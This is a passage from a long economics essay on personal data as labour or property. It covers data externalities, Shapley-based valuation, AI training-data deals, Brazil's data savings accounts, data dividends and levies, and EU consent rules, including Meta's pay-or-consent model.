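The figure for the ban is the least believable in the comparison because the example assumes that each of roughly 95,000 firms learns from all the others. A map company has little use for a bakery's sales records. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry, and the gain from sharing does disappear if other firms' data are useless to the buyer. A ban halves consumption in the full example, but with the eleven map companies it would cut output per person by about 14%. Jones and Tonetti say the model suits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. I trust the ranking of the arrangements more than the estimated differences between them.

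Consumer control also works only if nobody can make an exclusive deal. If the map company could pay Ana to keep her data from its rivals, it would, and the hoarding would return. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming either that the law forbids such deals or that people can't be held to them. They call the arrangement ownership, but an ordinary owner can sell to one buyer and promise not to sell to anyone else. Their result supports something closer to a right to license data that Ana can't sign away.

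Being unable to make exclusive deals hurts the seller, though. If Ana can always sell another copy, early buyers know that their rivals may soon have the same data. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp study this kind of commitment problem, which is severe for data because a seller can easily change their form without making them less useful. They conclude that even a monopolist in data may have limited power.

The model also assumes that selling data takes almost no effort. An intermediary buys data from consumers, bundles them and resells them to every firm, and the threat of new competitors keeps its profit at zero. Walsh (2018), in *How Much Is Your Private Data Worth — and Who Should Own It?*, reported that no such marketplace for individuals existed yet, and that designing one was among the next big questions for Jones and Tonetti. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the condition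 explicit, stating that consumer control comes close to the best outcome if consent works as a licence that people can grant easily and widely. It interprets India's Account Aggregator framework, which passes on people's financial records with their consent, as an attempt to make consent easy to grant.

Data prices may also not settle as neatly as the model assumes. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) proves that some markets with a few competing sellers have no stable prices. In certain cases, whatever the prices are, at least one seller could earn over 36% more by changing its own. Prices did settle in a simulated market where firms bought news data to predict share prices, but they took longer when there were very few sellers.

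### What Ana's data reveal about her neighbour

In Jones and Tonetti's model, Ana loses privacy only when firms use her own data. In practice, firms can also learn about her from the data of people like her, an effect economists call a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can lower the price of data and lead people to share too much.

Suppose a company wants to estimate how much Ana and her neighbour would each pay for car insurance. Before it has any data, its uncertainty about each amount is 1, measured as the variance, or average squared error, of its best guess. The two amounts have a correlation of 0.9, so if the company knew Ana's exactly, it could guess her neighbour's quite well. Each person's data give a noisy reading of the amount that person would pay, and the noise also has a variance of 1.

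If only Ana shares her data, the company's uncertainty about her falls by 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If only her neighbour shares, it falls by 0.9²/(1 + 1), or about 0.41, to 0.595, although Ana has told the company nothing. If Ana then shares as well, it falls by another 0.595²/(0.595 + 1), or about 0.22.

Suppose Ana wants 100 euros for each unit of uncertainty she gives up. She would ask for 50 euros if nobody else had shared, but only about 22 euros once her neighbour has, because most of what her data would reveal is already known. If the neighbour wants the same rate, the company can buy both people's data for about 44 euros, less than the 50 euros it would pay for one person's. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two people's data are cheaper than one person's whenever the square of the correlation is above about 0.72, and here it is 0.81.

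The same formula gives the result for larger groups in which every pair has a correlation of 0.9 and everyone puts the same value on privacy:

| Other people sharing | Fall in uncertainty about Ana without her data | Further fall if she shares | Payment Ana would accept | Total payment to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | €50.00 | €50 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.222 | €22.20 | €44 |
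| 10 | 0.802 | 0.033 | €3.27 | €36 |
| 100 | 0.889 | 0.011 | €1.11 | €112 |

Eleven people's data cost less than one person's, even though the company learns about all eleven. However large the group becomes, Ana's payment never falls below about 91 cents, because with a correlation of 0.9 her data always contains some information that the others' data does not.

The result depends on the correlation being very high. With a correlation of 0.3, one neighbour's data would lower Ana's price only from 50 to about 47 euros, and even an unlimited number of neighbours would lower it only to about 29. The effect is likely to be strong for traffic speed on a street and much weaker for something as personal as a medical history.

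### When people sell data they would rather keep

A low price doesn't prove that people care little about privacy. Suppose Ana and her neighbour each value their privacy at 200 euros per unit, while the information is worth only 100 euros per unit to the company. Ideally, neither would share. But if Ana expects her neighbour to sell, she expects to lose 81 euros' worth of privacy whatever she does. She would lose another 44 euros' worth by selling her own data, so she accepts 44 euros for it. Her neighbour reasons the same way. The company pays 89 euros for information worth 125 euros to it, while the neighbours lose privacy worth 251 euros in total. Together, the three parties are 125 euros worse off than if nobody had sold.

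People who care little about privacy can reveal information about people who care a lot when they share their own data. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if they reveal enough, closing the data market entirely would be an improvement. In one of their examples, with two groups of ten people, a fairly weak correlation between the groups is enough to make closing the market better.

More competition between buyers doesn't solve this problem, although it was the remedy for monopsony. When two platforms compete, some users may choose the one that knows less about people like them. This can raise the price of data, but it also separates users who would have benefited from sharing a network. In some cases the result is worse than with a single platform.

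Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a trusted third party should collect everyone's data and, before passing it on, remove whatever it reveals about people who have refused to share. In their model, this always does at least as well as leaving the market unregulated or shutting it down. But the third party needs the data of the people who refused to know what to remove. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can work only if the third party is fully reliable, and leave that problem aside.

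Under a labour-based right, a separate veto for each contributor is therefore weaker than it looks. Ana can withhold her own work, but she can't stop her neighbour from supplying a close substitute. The argument for collective bargaining is stronger here than in the monopsony account, because a group could restore the value of refusing by refusing together.

### When sharing helps other people

Data externalities can also be beneficial. In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan model an intermediary that pays consumers for their data and sells the data to a firm, which uses them to set prices. Consumers also see the pooled data and may learn something about what they want. If they already know their own preferences, sharing only helps the firm charge them more. But if many people misjudge a medical treatment in the same way, their pooled data would reveal the mistake and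 help each of them choose better. Sharing would then benefit everyone, yet it might not happen because the intermediary can't profit from it. Patients' needs differ, so the firm can't infer one patient's needs from another's data, and the intermediary has to pay each patient in full.

Whether the effect is positive or negative therefore depends on the type of data and how they are used. This is a reason to attach a right over reuse to particular uses instead of to the data as a whole. Ana might reasonably let medical researchers use a scan but withhold it from an insurer.

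Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan also show that when the intermediary collects data without names, each consumer's payment falls towards zero as the number of consumers grows. The total paid to consumers stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to their number. When the data identify people, each payment stays above zero because part of what each person reveals is unique. The intermediary earns more from anonymous data when consumers are similar, so it then has a reason to remove the names.

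This is awkward for the labour view, whose advantage over a personal right was that it could cover anonymous training data. A market pays each contributor almost nothing for such data, so any substantial payment would have to come from a law or a collective agreement. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that even large buyers of identifiable collections seldom pay the original creators, who were compensated in 7 of 24 major AI training deals.

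### Whose consent should count

A labour-based right belongs to the person who produced the data. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, offers a reason to give a right to the person affected by the data's reuse instead. Sun models a firm that passes a customer's record to a second seller, which then changes its prices for similar people who have never dealt with the first firm.

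Suppose some people would pay 3 for an insurance policy and others only 1. An insurer that quotes 1 sells to everyone, while one that quotes 3 sells only to the first group. Quoting a customer 3 earns more if the chance that they would pay it exceeds one third. The insurer puts that chance at 30% for Ana's neighbour, so it quotes her 1. Then a shop sells the insurer Ana's purchase history, and the insurer raises its estimate for people like Ana, including the neighbour, to 40%. It now quotes the neighbour 3, so she either pays 2 more or goes without insurance. Someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 30% would gain, because their quote would drop from 3 to 1.

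Sun compares a ban on disclosure, no rule, and a right for each customer to veto the use of someone else's record in setting the customer's own price. The veto does best because people refuse the uses that would harm them and allow those that bring a discount. It requires customers to know what they would have paid otherwise, which insurers don't normally tell them. The harm depends on the insurer's power over prices and disappears under perfect competition.

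Whether data-based pricing is worth restricting also depends on whether some shoppers would buy nothing without it. *The Source of Data Value* (2026) compares three sets of rules for a platform with two sellers, the first of which forbids data collection. Personalised offers can create extra sales if some shoppers find both sellers' standard prices too high, but if everyone already buys, the data may only change what people pay.

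Ana's neighbour did no work to produce Ana's purchase history, so a right based on labour gives the neighbour no say in its use. The neighbour needs a separate protection, which can conflict with Ana's right when Ana wants to sell a record that will raise the neighbour's prices.

### When too many people can refuse

A rule that gave everyone affected a veto would create what lawyers and economists call an anti-commons, in which a resource goes to waste because too many people can block its use. This is the opposite of the problem in a commons, where too many people may use a resource and wear it out.

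Ana's party photo shows how this can happen even if nobody objects to sharing. Suppose 100 developers want to use it, and the most they would pay ranges from 1 cent to 100 cents. Copying costs nothing, so, privacy aside, it would be best if all of them used it. A single owner would charge 50 cents and sell to about half of them, earning about 25 euros. But if Ana and her two friends each have to agree, and each sets a price separately, the best price for each is 25 cents. The photo then costs 75 cents, only about 25 developers buy it, and the three friends together earn less than 19 euros. With ten people in the picture, the total price would be about 91 cents and only nine developers would buy. Each person ignores the sales that the others lose when he or she raises the price.

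The photo and insurance examples have opposite pricing problems. When one person's data can replace another's, as with Ana and her neighbour, buyers can make people compete to sell, and the price collapses. The price is too high when a buyer needs everyone's agreement, because each person can hold out for more.

Most large datasets are still useful without everyone's data. If 99% of drivers agree to a new use of their speed readings, a map company can leave out the other 1% and lose very little. If the company needed unanimous consent and each driver independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, a group of 100 drivers would all agree about 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 would almost never all agree. Leaving people out works less well when those who refuse differ from the rest, for example when borrowers with missed payments refuse to share their data.

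Even then, the effort of asking can prevent useful sharing. If it takes Ana a minute to read a request and her readings are worth one cent, she will ignore it. If a million drivers did the same, data worth 10,000 euros would go unused. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report a similar barrier in AI training deals, where individual creators are too small for AI developers to negotiate with. Buyers also can't judge the quality of data without examining them, and anyone who examines data can copy them. Meanwhile, websites are adopting consent protocols that restrict automated copying and use by AI developers, which makes online data easier to withhold.

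A right modelled on labour would avoid most of the anti-commons problem for pooled data. Just as a worker can resign without closing the factory, Ana could take her readings out of the next traffic forecast without stopping the company from making one. Such a right doesn't help with the party photo, because Ana can't withdraw her part and leave her friends with theirs.

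## What contributors' data would earn

A map company that would lose almost nothing by leaving Ana's data out of its next forecast won't pay her much for them. But the forecast would be useless without any drivers' data, and the company may earn a good deal from it. Estimates of what a person's data are worth range from a few cents a year to several thousand dollars, and much of the difference comes from what people choose to measure.

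### Revenue per user, marginal value and Shapley share

Suppose a small map company has three users and earns 200 euros a month from a plain map. Live speed readings from one user would raise its monthly revenue to 260 euros, readings from two would raise it to 290, and readings from all three to 300.

Revenue per user is 100 euros, which includes revenue from the plain map as well as what the readings add. The marginal value of one driver's data is only 10 euros, because revenue would fall from 300 to 290 if that driver stopped sharing.

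The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a third measure in 1953. If the drivers join one at a time, the first adds 60 euros, the second 30 and the third 10. No driver has a better claim to be first, so each driver's Shapley share is their average contribution over all six possible orders, which is 33.33 euros. The three shares add up to the full 100 euros the readings bring in, while the three marginal values add up to only 30.

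But the readings would be worth nothing without the company's software. If the company also counts as a participant that can join at any point, it gets 62.50 of the 100 euros and each driver gets 12.50. So people who agree to use Shapley shares can still disagree about whom to include in the calculation.

The same measures give very different results for Meta. Its advertising revenue of $196.2 billion in 2025, divided by the 3.58 billion people who used its apps each day that December, comes to about $55 a person. That is a worldwide average, and Ana's figure would probably be higher, because advertisers pay more to reach people in rich countries. Meta could pay out far less than $55 a person, because that figure doesn't account for its costs.

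The other two measures require a guess about how much the data add. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, more than 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta could still use what people did on its own apps, so suppose that personal data as a whole bring in a fifth of its advertising revenue, or about $39 billion. If everyone's data were equally useful, each person's Shapley share would be about $11 a year.

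The marginal value of one person's data depends on how quickly the gains from more data level off. In Jones and Tonetti's main example, doubling the data raises output by about 4%. If Meta's $39 billion followed the same curve, losing one person's data would cost the company about 66 cents a year. But that curve is based on a guess about the whole economy, and data may matter more to Meta than to most firms. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report steeper curves for language models, whose performance rises with the amount of training data raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. With those exponents, the marginal value would be between $3.30 and $5.50 a year, assuming revenue rises in step with performance.

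| Measure | Each driver, per month | Each Meta user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per user | €100 | $55 |
| Shapley share, contributors only | €33.33 | $11 |
| Shapley share, company included | €12.50 | $0.62 |
| Marginal value | €10 | $0.66 |

Including Meta in the calculation makes a huge difference because data from 1% of users would produce about three-quarters of the gain. Meta would therefore lose little if any one person withheld their data, but the data would be worth nothing without Meta.

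### Which measure a wage would follow

An employer in a competitive market pays a worker roughly what it would lose if that worker left. If the tenth fruit picker adds 80 euros' worth of fruit a day, competing farms will bid the daily wage towards 80 euros for all ten pickers, even though the first picker hired added far more. A wage for data would also follow marginal value, so each driver in the example would receive 10 euros and the company would keep 70 of the 100 euros that the readings bring in.

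This weakens the argument that buyer power explains why people earn so little from their data. Breaking up a monopsony would raise the price at most to marginal value. Marginal value did not fall in the earlier example of a single map company, where every unit of data was worth 10 however many the company already had. When each extra unit adds less than the last, even perfect competition would pay Ana only about 66 cents a year for her use of Meta's apps. The price could be lower still, because her neighbours' data reveal much of what hers do.

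Some data have a higher marginal value because they are hard to replace, such as translations from a rare language or, for Ana's next lender, her repayment record. For most by-product data, though, contributors would receive anything close to their Shapley share only if a law required it or they bargained as a group. The company would lose 100 euros of revenue if the three drivers left together, but only 10 if one left alone.

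Calculating Shapley shares is also hard. With three drivers, the company needs to know what its forecast would be worth with each of eight combinations of drivers, including none. With twenty drivers there are more than a million combinations, and for an AI model each one could mean training the model again. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou showed how to estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which contributors could be added, which makes the method usable on small datasets. For models that train on millions of sources, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas consider the problem computationally intractable.

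People can also manipulate the shares. If one driver opens a second account and submits the same readings twice, the forecast doesn't improve, but the two accounts together receive about 42 euros instead of 33, and the honest drivers' shares drop to about 29 euros each. Under marginal value, both copies would instead be worth zero, because the company could lose either one without making the forecast worse.

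### Posner and Weyl's $20,000

Posner and Weyl gave a much larger estimate in *Radical Markets*, suggesting that a family of four could eventually gain more than $20,000 a year from its data. They imagined AI growing to about a tenth of the economy over a couple of decades, with contributors receiving about two-thirds of the income from it, roughly labour's share of income in the economy as a whole.

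The arithmetic works. The US economy produced about $20 trillion in 2018. Two-thirds of a tenth of that is $1.33 trillion, or about $4,100 a person and $16,000 for a family of four. The economy now produces about $30 trillion, so the same calculation gives a family of four more than $23,000.

The two-thirds share is much harder to defend than the size of the AI industry. In the rest of the economy, that share pays all workers, including engineers, managers and cleaners. AI companies have such employees too, as well as large bills for chips and electricity, so contributors could hardly receive all of it. The estimate also assumes that data are worth as much to AI as labour is to other industries. If contributors instead received the 6% that Jones and Tonetti's example implies for data, the family's income would be about $2,100. AI probably depends on data more than the average industry does,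 so the right figure could be well above that, but nobody has measured it.

The first assumption may still turn out to be right, because the couple of decades haven't passed and AI has since become a very large business. The prices AI developers have paid for data are a better test of the second assumption.

### What AI developers pay for

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled their list of deals from public announcements, company filings and press reports. The sums vary enormously, and the largest ones go to organisations that already hold a great deal of material:

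| Seller | Material | Reported price | What the people behind it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | News articles | More than $250 million over five years | Nothing for the journalists |
| Reddit | Users' posts | About $60 million a year | Nothing for the users |
| Tempus | Anonymised patient and genetic records | $200 million over three years | Nothing for the patients |
| Freepik | About 200 million stock images | About $6 million | Nothing for the image makers |
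| HarperCollins | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | Half for the author |
| Independent musicians | Songs | €0.30 to €2 a track | Direct payment |
| Video makers | Unpublished footage | $1 to $4 a minute | Direct payment |
| Mercor | Material that experts produce to order | Revenue of about $450 million a year | An hourly rate |

Seven of the 24 deals paid the original creators, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record only nine of the other 17 as paying them nothing. The remaining eight include three in which it is unclear whether the creators received anything, one with a partial payment through a royalty fund, two where the question hardly applies, and the $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors over unauthorised copies of books. That settlement came to about $3,000 a book, more than the $2,500 an author earns from the HarperCollins arrangement, but it compensated authors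 for copying that had already happened.

All seven deals that paid creators involved people who wrote, performed or filmed something, or who were hired to produce data. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for example, get 25% of its AI revenue because their union secured that share. Mercor finds specialists for AI companies, which need expert answers that don't exist anywhere yet. Unlike Ana in her work as a driver, these people have either a finished work that a buyer can identify or a skill that a buyer has to pay for by the hour.

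How developers train models helps explain the difference. Early training uses huge collections, mostly of public text, in which no single page matters much. Later stages use smaller, carefully prepared sets of examples that sell at a premium. Once the model is in use, its customers constantly supply feedback without pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this an implicit exchange of data for a free or cheap service.

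By-product data fall into that category, but they aren't worthless. Reddit could sell its users' posts because there were so many of them. The site had about 73 million daily users when it made the Google deal, so an equal split of the money would have given each about 82 cents a year. Patients' records are probably worth much more per person, but the patients in the Tempus deal got nothing either, because buyers pay whoever can deliver the whole collection.

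Ana's data would do no better. Freepik's images sold for 2 to 4 cents each, so her party photo might earn a few cents, to be split with two friends. The map company has already obtained her driving data through its terms of use and would keep them in-house. None of the listed deals resembles a payment to ordinary drivers for their location data.

The totals also fall far short of Posner and Weyl's figure. The content licences with a stated price add up to less than $500 million a year, even counting generously where a deal lasts several years. If the sellers had shared all of it equally among people in the United States, each would have received less than $1.50 a year. The list leaves out private deals, but the total would have to be more than 3,000 times larger to provide the $5,000 a person needed to reach their figure for a family of four.

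### Brazil's data savings accounts

In April 2025 Dataprev, a Brazilian state-owned technology company, announced a partnership with the Californian firm DrumWave to create individual "data savings accounts" (Dataprev, 2025). Daros, in *In a world first, Brazilians will soon be able to sell*, called it the first nationwide initiative of its kind. According to Marketplace, people's data would collect in a digital wallet, the dWallet, as they shopped and browsed. Companies would bid for the data, and each person would decide whether to sell.

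The announcement described data as "investment capital" that would earn compound interest, and it promised a digital minimum income. This treats users more as investors than as workers, and it promises more than a data market can easily deliver. A bank can pay interest on savings because borrowers pay to use the money, but a wallet of data earns money only when someone buys the data, and old data may be worth less than new. Even if someone could deposit $11 a year, the generous Shapley figure for Meta, and earn 5% interest, they would have only about $138 after ten years. An income that depends on what buyers will pay isn't a minimum income in the usual sense.

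The pilot was smaller than the announcement suggested. A spokesperson told Global Government Forum (*Brazilian pilot explores letting citizens control*, 2025) that it was at an "embryonic stage" and would focus on data about payroll loans, whose repayments come out of the borrower's wages. A 2023 bill that would give people property rights over their data, and payment for its use, was still before Congress.

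Pedro Bastos, a researcher at Data Privacy Brazil, feared that vulnerable people would accept any offer and that buyers might use the data against them. A recent survey classed 29% of Brazilians aged 15 to 64 as functionally illiterate, and another 36% had only elementary literacy. The risk is especially serious for loan data, because a poor worker might sell a record for a small sum and a lender might later use it to refuse them credit.

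DrumWave had already tried to work with another state technology company, Serpro. Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) opened an inquiry into that agreement in July 2022 after press reports about secret negotiations. According to the ANPD's *Instauração de procedimento de fiscalização* (2022), the two companies were only testing whether the business was feasible and not yet sharing personal data, so the regulator saw no need to act. The ANPD told Serpro to report back if that changed.

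By late 2026 the Brazilian government was describing its plans for data differently. The Government of Brazil's *Contribution by Brazil to the CSTD 2026-2027 priority theme* (2026), prepared for a United Nations panel in November, includes long answers from Dataprev about linking government databases, but nothing about the dWallet or paying citizens. In the same document, the data protection authority wrote that equitable governance means treating data as "a collective good — not a commodity". Dataprev's omission doesn't prove that the pilot has ended, since the panel didn't ask about it. But the panel did ask how Brazil shares the benefits of data, and a successful payment scheme would have been an obvious example.

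### Apps that buy recordings and browsing data

Commercial apps have offered people much more than a few cents, though usually for especially revealing data. In 2025 the American app Neon paid 30 cents a minute for recordings of phone calls between its users, and up to $30 a day for calls to other people. It sold the recordings to AI companies. That September it reached second place among social networking apps in Apple's US store, and people downloaded it about 75,000 times in one day. It went offline within days, after reporters from the news site TechCrunch found that users could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts.

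Neon's rate for talking to a friend came to $18 an hour, well above the US federal minimum wage. That gives people a reason to make calls they wouldn't otherwise make and to keep talking, so the recordings are less of a by-product. The company may then be paying for conversations that sound less and less like ordinary ones.

From 2016 Facebook bought data directly, paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install a research app that could monitor almost everything they did on their phones, including their web browsing. After TechCrunch reported this in January 2019, Apple disabled the app on iPhones because Facebook had distributed it under a licence meant for its employees.

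Those payments could reach $240 a year, more than four times what Meta now earns per user from advertising. They were this high because Facebook was paying for a sample. A small panel can show which rival apps are becoming popular among millions of people, so its first members are very valuable and additional members add very little. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these prices about what companies would pay if everyone signed up.

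### Paying everyone a share

Governments could avoid working out what each person's data are worth by collecting money from companies and sharing it out. In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "data dividend" that would give the state's consumers a share of the wealth that companies create from their data. He asked his staff to develop a plan, but the state legislature didn't pass one in the years that followed. The dividend is an example of the tax option that Savona compared with wages and licences.

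A dividend can pay more than a competitive wage because it doesn't have to follow marginal value. If Meta handed over a tenth of its 2025 advertising revenue, each daily user would receive about $5.50, eight times the 66 cents calculated earlier. A government could also include people such as Ana's neighbour, who never open the apps but whom companies learn about from other people's data. Companies could pay the dividend without keeping a detailed record of each person's contribution.

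Unlike a wage, a dividend doesn't reward people for producing better or rarer data. A translator of a rare language would receive the same as someone who had never translated a sentence, so there would be no reason to expect payment to improve the data. A dividend also gives people no bargaining power. Ana would get her $5.50 whether or not she shared anything, and refusing to share would put no pressure on the company. She would lose little, because she had little to gain from a wage, but a specialist could lose a good deal.

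A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would go further and give Americans part-ownership of the companies. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) describes a one-time tax that would transfer 50% of the stock of the largest American AI companies to a public fund worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of the fund annually would give every American about $1,000 a year. Companies with other businesses would have to separate out their AI business so that the public owned a share of that part.

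In a statement that McNeal quotes, Sanders justifies the bill partly by saying that AI draws on what humanity has learned and on what tens of millions of people have created. That is close to the argument for data as labour, but people would receive equal payments as owners of capital. A family of four would receive about $4,000 a year, a fifth of Posner and Weyl's estimate, without having to prove that it had contributed anything.

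The payment would depend on share prices and on Congress leaving the fund alone, while a wage depends on continuing to do the work. If the companies' value fell, a fund that owns half of their stock would lose value too, and a dividend set at 5% of the fund would shrink, although McNeal writes that only the companies would face the losses.

Under the bill, a seven-member commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that would harm the public. A wage usually doesn't come with that kind of control. But the president would choose the commission's members from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. So Ana's American counterpart would have about as much say over the reuse of her photo as a voter has over any other decision by a federal agency.

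Levies on AI training are narrower. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies pay a percentage of what they earn in the EU from selling access to models trained on publicly available content, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. The French AI company Mistral had called for a European levy earlier in the year, and Open Future consulted Mistral about the design.

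The money would go into a single EU fund. The larger part would go to creators and other rightholders through the organisations that already collect their royalties, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters would get a fixed share for looking after public content. Open Future argues that individual licences can't distribute money this way, because they are deals between the largest developers and the largest rightholders and leave out everyone smaller.

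Creators couldn't sign away their claim to the money, which would make it more secure than an ordinary author's fee. But Open Future hasn't proposed a percentage, so nobody can yet say what an author would earn. Each billion euros in the fund would come to about €2.20 for each person in the EU, although the proposal would concentrate the money on far fewer people.

The levy does little for the contributors with the weakest claim to a wage. It covers only publicly available content, so it excludes the map company's location data and the bank's repayment records. Ana might qualify as the author of her party photo if she had posted it publicly, but a royalty organisation would hardly find it worth the effort to pay her.

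The levy would also end creators' power under European copyright law to keep published work out of most commercial AI training by reserving their rights. Developers could train on anything publicly available, and creators who objected would have to put their work behind a paywall or some other access control. An illustrator who wanted to refuse one AI company would have to restrict everyone's access to the pictures, whereas a worker can turn down one employer and still work for another.

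## What consent to reuse would require

A levy or a dividend pays people without asking their permission. For Ana to allow one use of her data and refuse another, someone has to ask her, and her answer has to bind whoever holds the data. The request must name the purpose, and each new use needs her consent. She must be able to refuse without losing the service, and to withdraw her consent later. If a firm passes the data on, her decision must also bind the recipient.

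If the map company asked to use her trips for traffic forecasts, it would have to ask again before giving them to an insurer. It would also have to let her keep using the map if she refused. If she agreed and later changed her mind, both companies would have to stop using her trips.

### What the GDPR already provides

When a firm relies on consent, the GDPR meets most of these requirements on paper. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), a report by BEUC, Europe's umbrella group for consumer organisations, explains that consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and that withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

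But consent is only one of six grounds on which a firm may use personal data. The others allow it to use the data to carry out a contract, obey a legal duty, protect someone's life, perform a public task, or pursue its own "legitimate interests" if the person's interests don't outweigh them. The bank doesn't need Ana's consent to record her instalments, because the loan contract and accounting law both justify it. Meta relied on legitimate interests in May 2025 when it began training AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU, and a court in Cologne rejected a consumer group's attempt to stop it.

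The choice of legal ground matters most when Ana does nothing. A firm that relies on consent has to wait until she agrees, while one that relies on legitimate interests can start at once and has to reconsider only if she objects. If she does, it may still carry on if it has compelling reasons, except in direct marketing, where it must stop.

Whatever its legal ground, a firm must state its purposes when it collects data and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. This rule, called purpose limitation, is the closest thing in the GDPR to a right over reuse, but it doesn't always require the firm to ask again. If Ana consented to the first use, regulators expect the firm to ask her again before using the data for a new purpose. If the firm relied on another ground, it judges for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering the context,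 the sensitivity of the data and the likely consequences for her. On that basis, the map company could probably use her trips to find dangerous junctions, but could hardly use them to help an insurer set her premium.

Withdrawing consent stops future use but doesn't make earlier use unlawful. Ana can then have the data erased, unless the firm has another legal ground for keeping them, as the bank does with its accounts. A firm that erases data must also tell the firms it shared them with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

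In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice extended this duty to the withdrawal of consent. A subscriber had told the Belgian phone company Proximus to stop listing a number in its directories. Several publishers relied on the same consent, so the court held that the subscriber could withdraw it through any one of them and that Proximus had to pass the withdrawal on.

| Requirement | When the firm relies on consent | When the firm relies on legitimate interests |
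|---|---|---|
| **Names the purpose** | Yes, in the request | Yes, in a notice |
| **Covers each new use** | New purpose, new request | Only a notice, if the purposes are compatible |
| **Refusable without losing the service** | In principle, but firms dispute what this means | Ana can object, but the firm may override her |
| **Revocable** | At any time, for future use | Only through an objection |
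| **Travels with the data** | Firm must pass on withdrawal and erasure | Firm must pass on erasure |

In neither case does Ana's answer follow the data once they are anonymous, because the GDPR then no longer applies.

### Consent as a form of payment

Someone who is paid 100 euros to label a thousand pictures can't demand the labels back a month later. But if the social network paid Ana 100 euros to train on her photos for ten years, she could withdraw her consent the next day, because she can't sign away that right. The network could get around this by paying her month by month for as long as she agreed. Leaving would then resemble resigning from a job, though anyone who badly needed the money would still feel pressure to consent.

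The EU's Digital Content Directive, which has applied since January 2022, gives consumers rights when an app or online service is faulty. It treats personal data somewhat like payment, because it also protects people who provide data instead of money, unless the firm uses the data only to supply the service or meet a legal duty. The European Commission's 2015 draft described personal data as "counter-performance", the legal term for what one side gives in return for the other's promise. Lawmakers dropped the term after the EU's data protection supervisor objected to treating a fundamental right as a commodity. If the social network stops working properly, Ana can insist on a repair or end the contract, but she can't get a partial refund because she paid no money.

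Under German law, if she withdraws consent, the contract stays valid and the firm can't claim compensation from her, but it may end the service if the firm can't reasonably be expected to continue it. She can therefore break her promise of data and risk losing only the service. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice in September 2025 whether a firm may advertise such a service as free, and BEUC was still waiting for an answer in March 2026.

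### Pay or consent

In November 2023 Meta asked European users of Facebook and Instagram to either agree to full use of their data for advertising or pay for a subscription without adverts. The subscription cost 9.99 euros a month on the web. That is about 120 euros a year, more than twice the $55 Meta now earns per user worldwide.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, responded in April 2024. Ginn's *EDPB Adopts Opinion on the Validity of the “Consent or Pay” Model* reports the board's conclusion that in most cases large platforms can't get valid consent by offering only a choice between consenting and paying. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* lists the board's concerns, including all-or-nothing choices and fees high enough to push people into agreeing.

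The opinion guides regulators but doesn't decide any case, and it covers only large platforms. The board promised wider guidelines, but in October 2025 Contentpass (2025), which sells such subscription systems to publishers, was still asking for them and said that smaller sites faced legal uncertainty in many EU countries.

The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law for a few very large "gatekeeper" platforms, is stricter. Gatekeepers need consent to use third-party data for advertising, and must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025 the Commission found that Meta had broken this rule and fined it 200 million euros. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* notes that the decision covers only March to November 2024, when users had just the two options.

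Meta is challenging the decision in court. Lamb (2025), in *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, argues on Meta's behalf that the Court of Justice accepted in July 2023 that a dominant firm can get valid consent by offering a paid alternative. Even if Meta is right about the GDPR, it could still lose. According to *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, the Commission bases the ban on charging for the less personalised version on a separate Digital Markets Act requirement that users have a "specific choice". Meta's pleas appeared in October 2025, and such cases often take years.

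Meanwhile, Meta added a free version with less personalised adverts in November 2024 and revised it in January 2026 after talks with the Commission, which planned to collect evidence on how many people use it (European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025)). BEUC tested the new screens and found that users still choose between paying and seeing adverts before they learn of the less personalised version. Those who pick it have their browsing interrupted by advert breaks. BEUC is not neutral, as it has filed complaints against Meta, but its objection to the breaks is good, because having less data about someone is no reason to interrupt them.

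National regulators are also acting under the GDPR. In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Meta 805 million euros over Facebook (Garante Privacy's *Facebook*), roughly half a percent of its 2025 advertising revenue. The authority also ordered Meta to get specific consent for access to data, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *A Meta pesa più il consenso della multa* (2026) predicts that this will cost Meta more than the fine.

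### The tax on free accounts

Italy's tax authority says that people who open a free account are exchanging their data for it. VAT, the European sales tax, also applies to barter, so the authority wants 887.6 million euros from Meta, about 140 million from LinkedIn and 12.5 million from X, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy takes Meta, X and LinkedIn to court over unpaid tax*. If the whole Meta claim is tax at Italy's standard rate of 22%, it implies the accounts are worth about 4 billion euros.

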